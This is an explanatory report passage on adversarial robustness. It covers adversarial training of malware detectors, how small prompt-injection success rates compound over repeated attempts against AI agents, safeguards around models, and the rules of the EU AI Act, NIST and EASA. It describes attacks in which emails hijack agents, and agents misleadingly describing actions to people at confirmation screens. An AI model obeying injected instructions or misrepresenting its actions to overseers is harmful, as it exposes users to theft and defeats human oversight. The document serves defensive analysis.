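Malware detectors are certain to face attackers, because malware writers want to get past them. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to disguise malicious Android apps by adding pieces of code from harmless ones, which leaves the malicious behaviour intact. They used the attacker for 15 rounds of adversarial training on seven detectors, then trained new white-box attackers against the retrained detectors. The new attackers got 9.9% of the malware past the detectors on average, and an older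 attack method got 16.3% past.

When McFadden and colleagues used the older method for adversarial training instead, their own attacker still succeeded 62.4% of the time. Because the older method tends to reuse a small set of code pieces, this result is further evidence that training attacks need variety. Training on attacks also helped in a smaller study of Windows programs, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), where adding correctly labelled adversarial malware to the training data consistently reduced evasion.

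The protection depended heavily on which pieces of code the attacker could add. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained with only half of the pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an attacker with the full collection.

Malware and harmless apps also change over time, so detectors face distribution shift as well as new attacks. The usual remedy is to label some recent apps each month and retrain. The next table shows results over three years against an attacker that never changes. The detection score, F1, combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

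| Training | Average F1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Standard, with monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, with ordinary monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial, with new attacks in each month's retraining | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Retraining on recent apps handled most of the distribution shift but did almost nothing against the attack. Adversarial training did the reverse, and ordinary updates gradually undid part of its protection, so a developer needs to keep doing both for as long as the detector is in use. Adversarial training also lowered first-month F1 from 80.4 to 74.8. The attack success rates below 1% apply only to the unchanging attacker, and the rates of 10–16% better indicate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

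### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A malware author can submit many versions of a program, and someone attacking an AI agent can send it many emails. The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, shows how quickly small success rates add up. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of stronger prompt injections still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, 100 attempts would give

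1 − 0.962^100 ≈ 98%

For GPT-Red's direct injections, OpenAI gives a failure rate of 0.05%. Over 1,000 attempts, this becomes

1 − 0.9995^1,000 ≈ 39%

Attempts are rarely independent, so the true chance of a success may be lower or higher. It is lower if the model is weak in some situations and strong in others. Suppose attacks succeed 38% of the time in one-tenth of situations and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 3.8%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen situation have only about a 10% chance of producing a success, because repeated attempts don't help in the other nine-tenths.

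The chance is higher if attackers learn from their failures or share what works. An average over many attempts also hides how effective the best attack is. If an attacker finds one email that works reliably, they can send it to every user of the same model, so a 0.05% rate is a poor guide to how many people the attack could harm.

The formula also implies that an attack's success rate must be at most about 0.001% per attempt to keep the chance of any success in 1,000 independent attempts below 1%. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes roughly 300,000 independent test attempts with no successes. The result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

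### Safeguards around the model

Since training cannot remove every failure, developers also limit what a failure can do. The main safeguards have different weaknesses.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A guarantee for every input in a stated range | Mostly practical for small networks and narrow properties |
| Input checks | A chance to remove or catch an attack before the model acts on it | Some attacks get through, and masks can hide useful information |
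| Redundant sensors or models | The attacker must fool several parts at once | One attack may fool them all |
| Limited permissions | A fooled model can do less harm | The model can also do less useful work |
| Human confirmation | A person can stop a harmful action | The person may be tired, or may see only what the fooled model shows |

The most direct evidence supports verification and input checks, and includes the proofs for collision avoidance and the results with masks on road signs. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that checks that detect or clean up altered medical images give no guarantee when they miss an attack.

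*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes having several networks vote on a sign. Voting works best when the networks make different mistakes, but an adversarial example that fools one network often fools the others. Errors from a different type of sensor are likely to be more independent, since a sticker that hides a pedestrian from a camera would not usually hide them from radar.

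Limited permissions work even if the attacker completely controls the model. An agent with no access to a bank account can't send money, whatever instructions an email contains. Human confirmation is weaker because the agent's description of an action can be misleading, as it was in many of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. A confirmation screen is safer if ordinary software, rather than the model, fills in the recipient and amount.

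Several safeguards together can achieve much more than any one of them. OpenAI argues that severe harm from GPT-5.6 would require a chain of steps, and says it placed barriers throughout. If an attacker gets past each of three barriers 10% of the time, the chance of passing all three is 0.1% if the barriers fail independently, but the chance is still 10% if the same trick defeats them all. OpenAI therefore has to test the whole system as well as each barrier.

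### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. The article names redundancy and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but it does not require adversarial training.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates that now apply depend on whether lawmakers adopted that proposal, and in what form.

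The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and describes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences. It is voluntary and does not require any of these defences.

The European aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for stronger evidence. According to Christensen and colleagues, it wants developers to show that a model behaves stably and robustly in all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones. Testing a sample of cases is not enough, because no finite test set covers every possible input. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net can meet several of the objectives in EASA's guidance even if the network inside has had only standard training.
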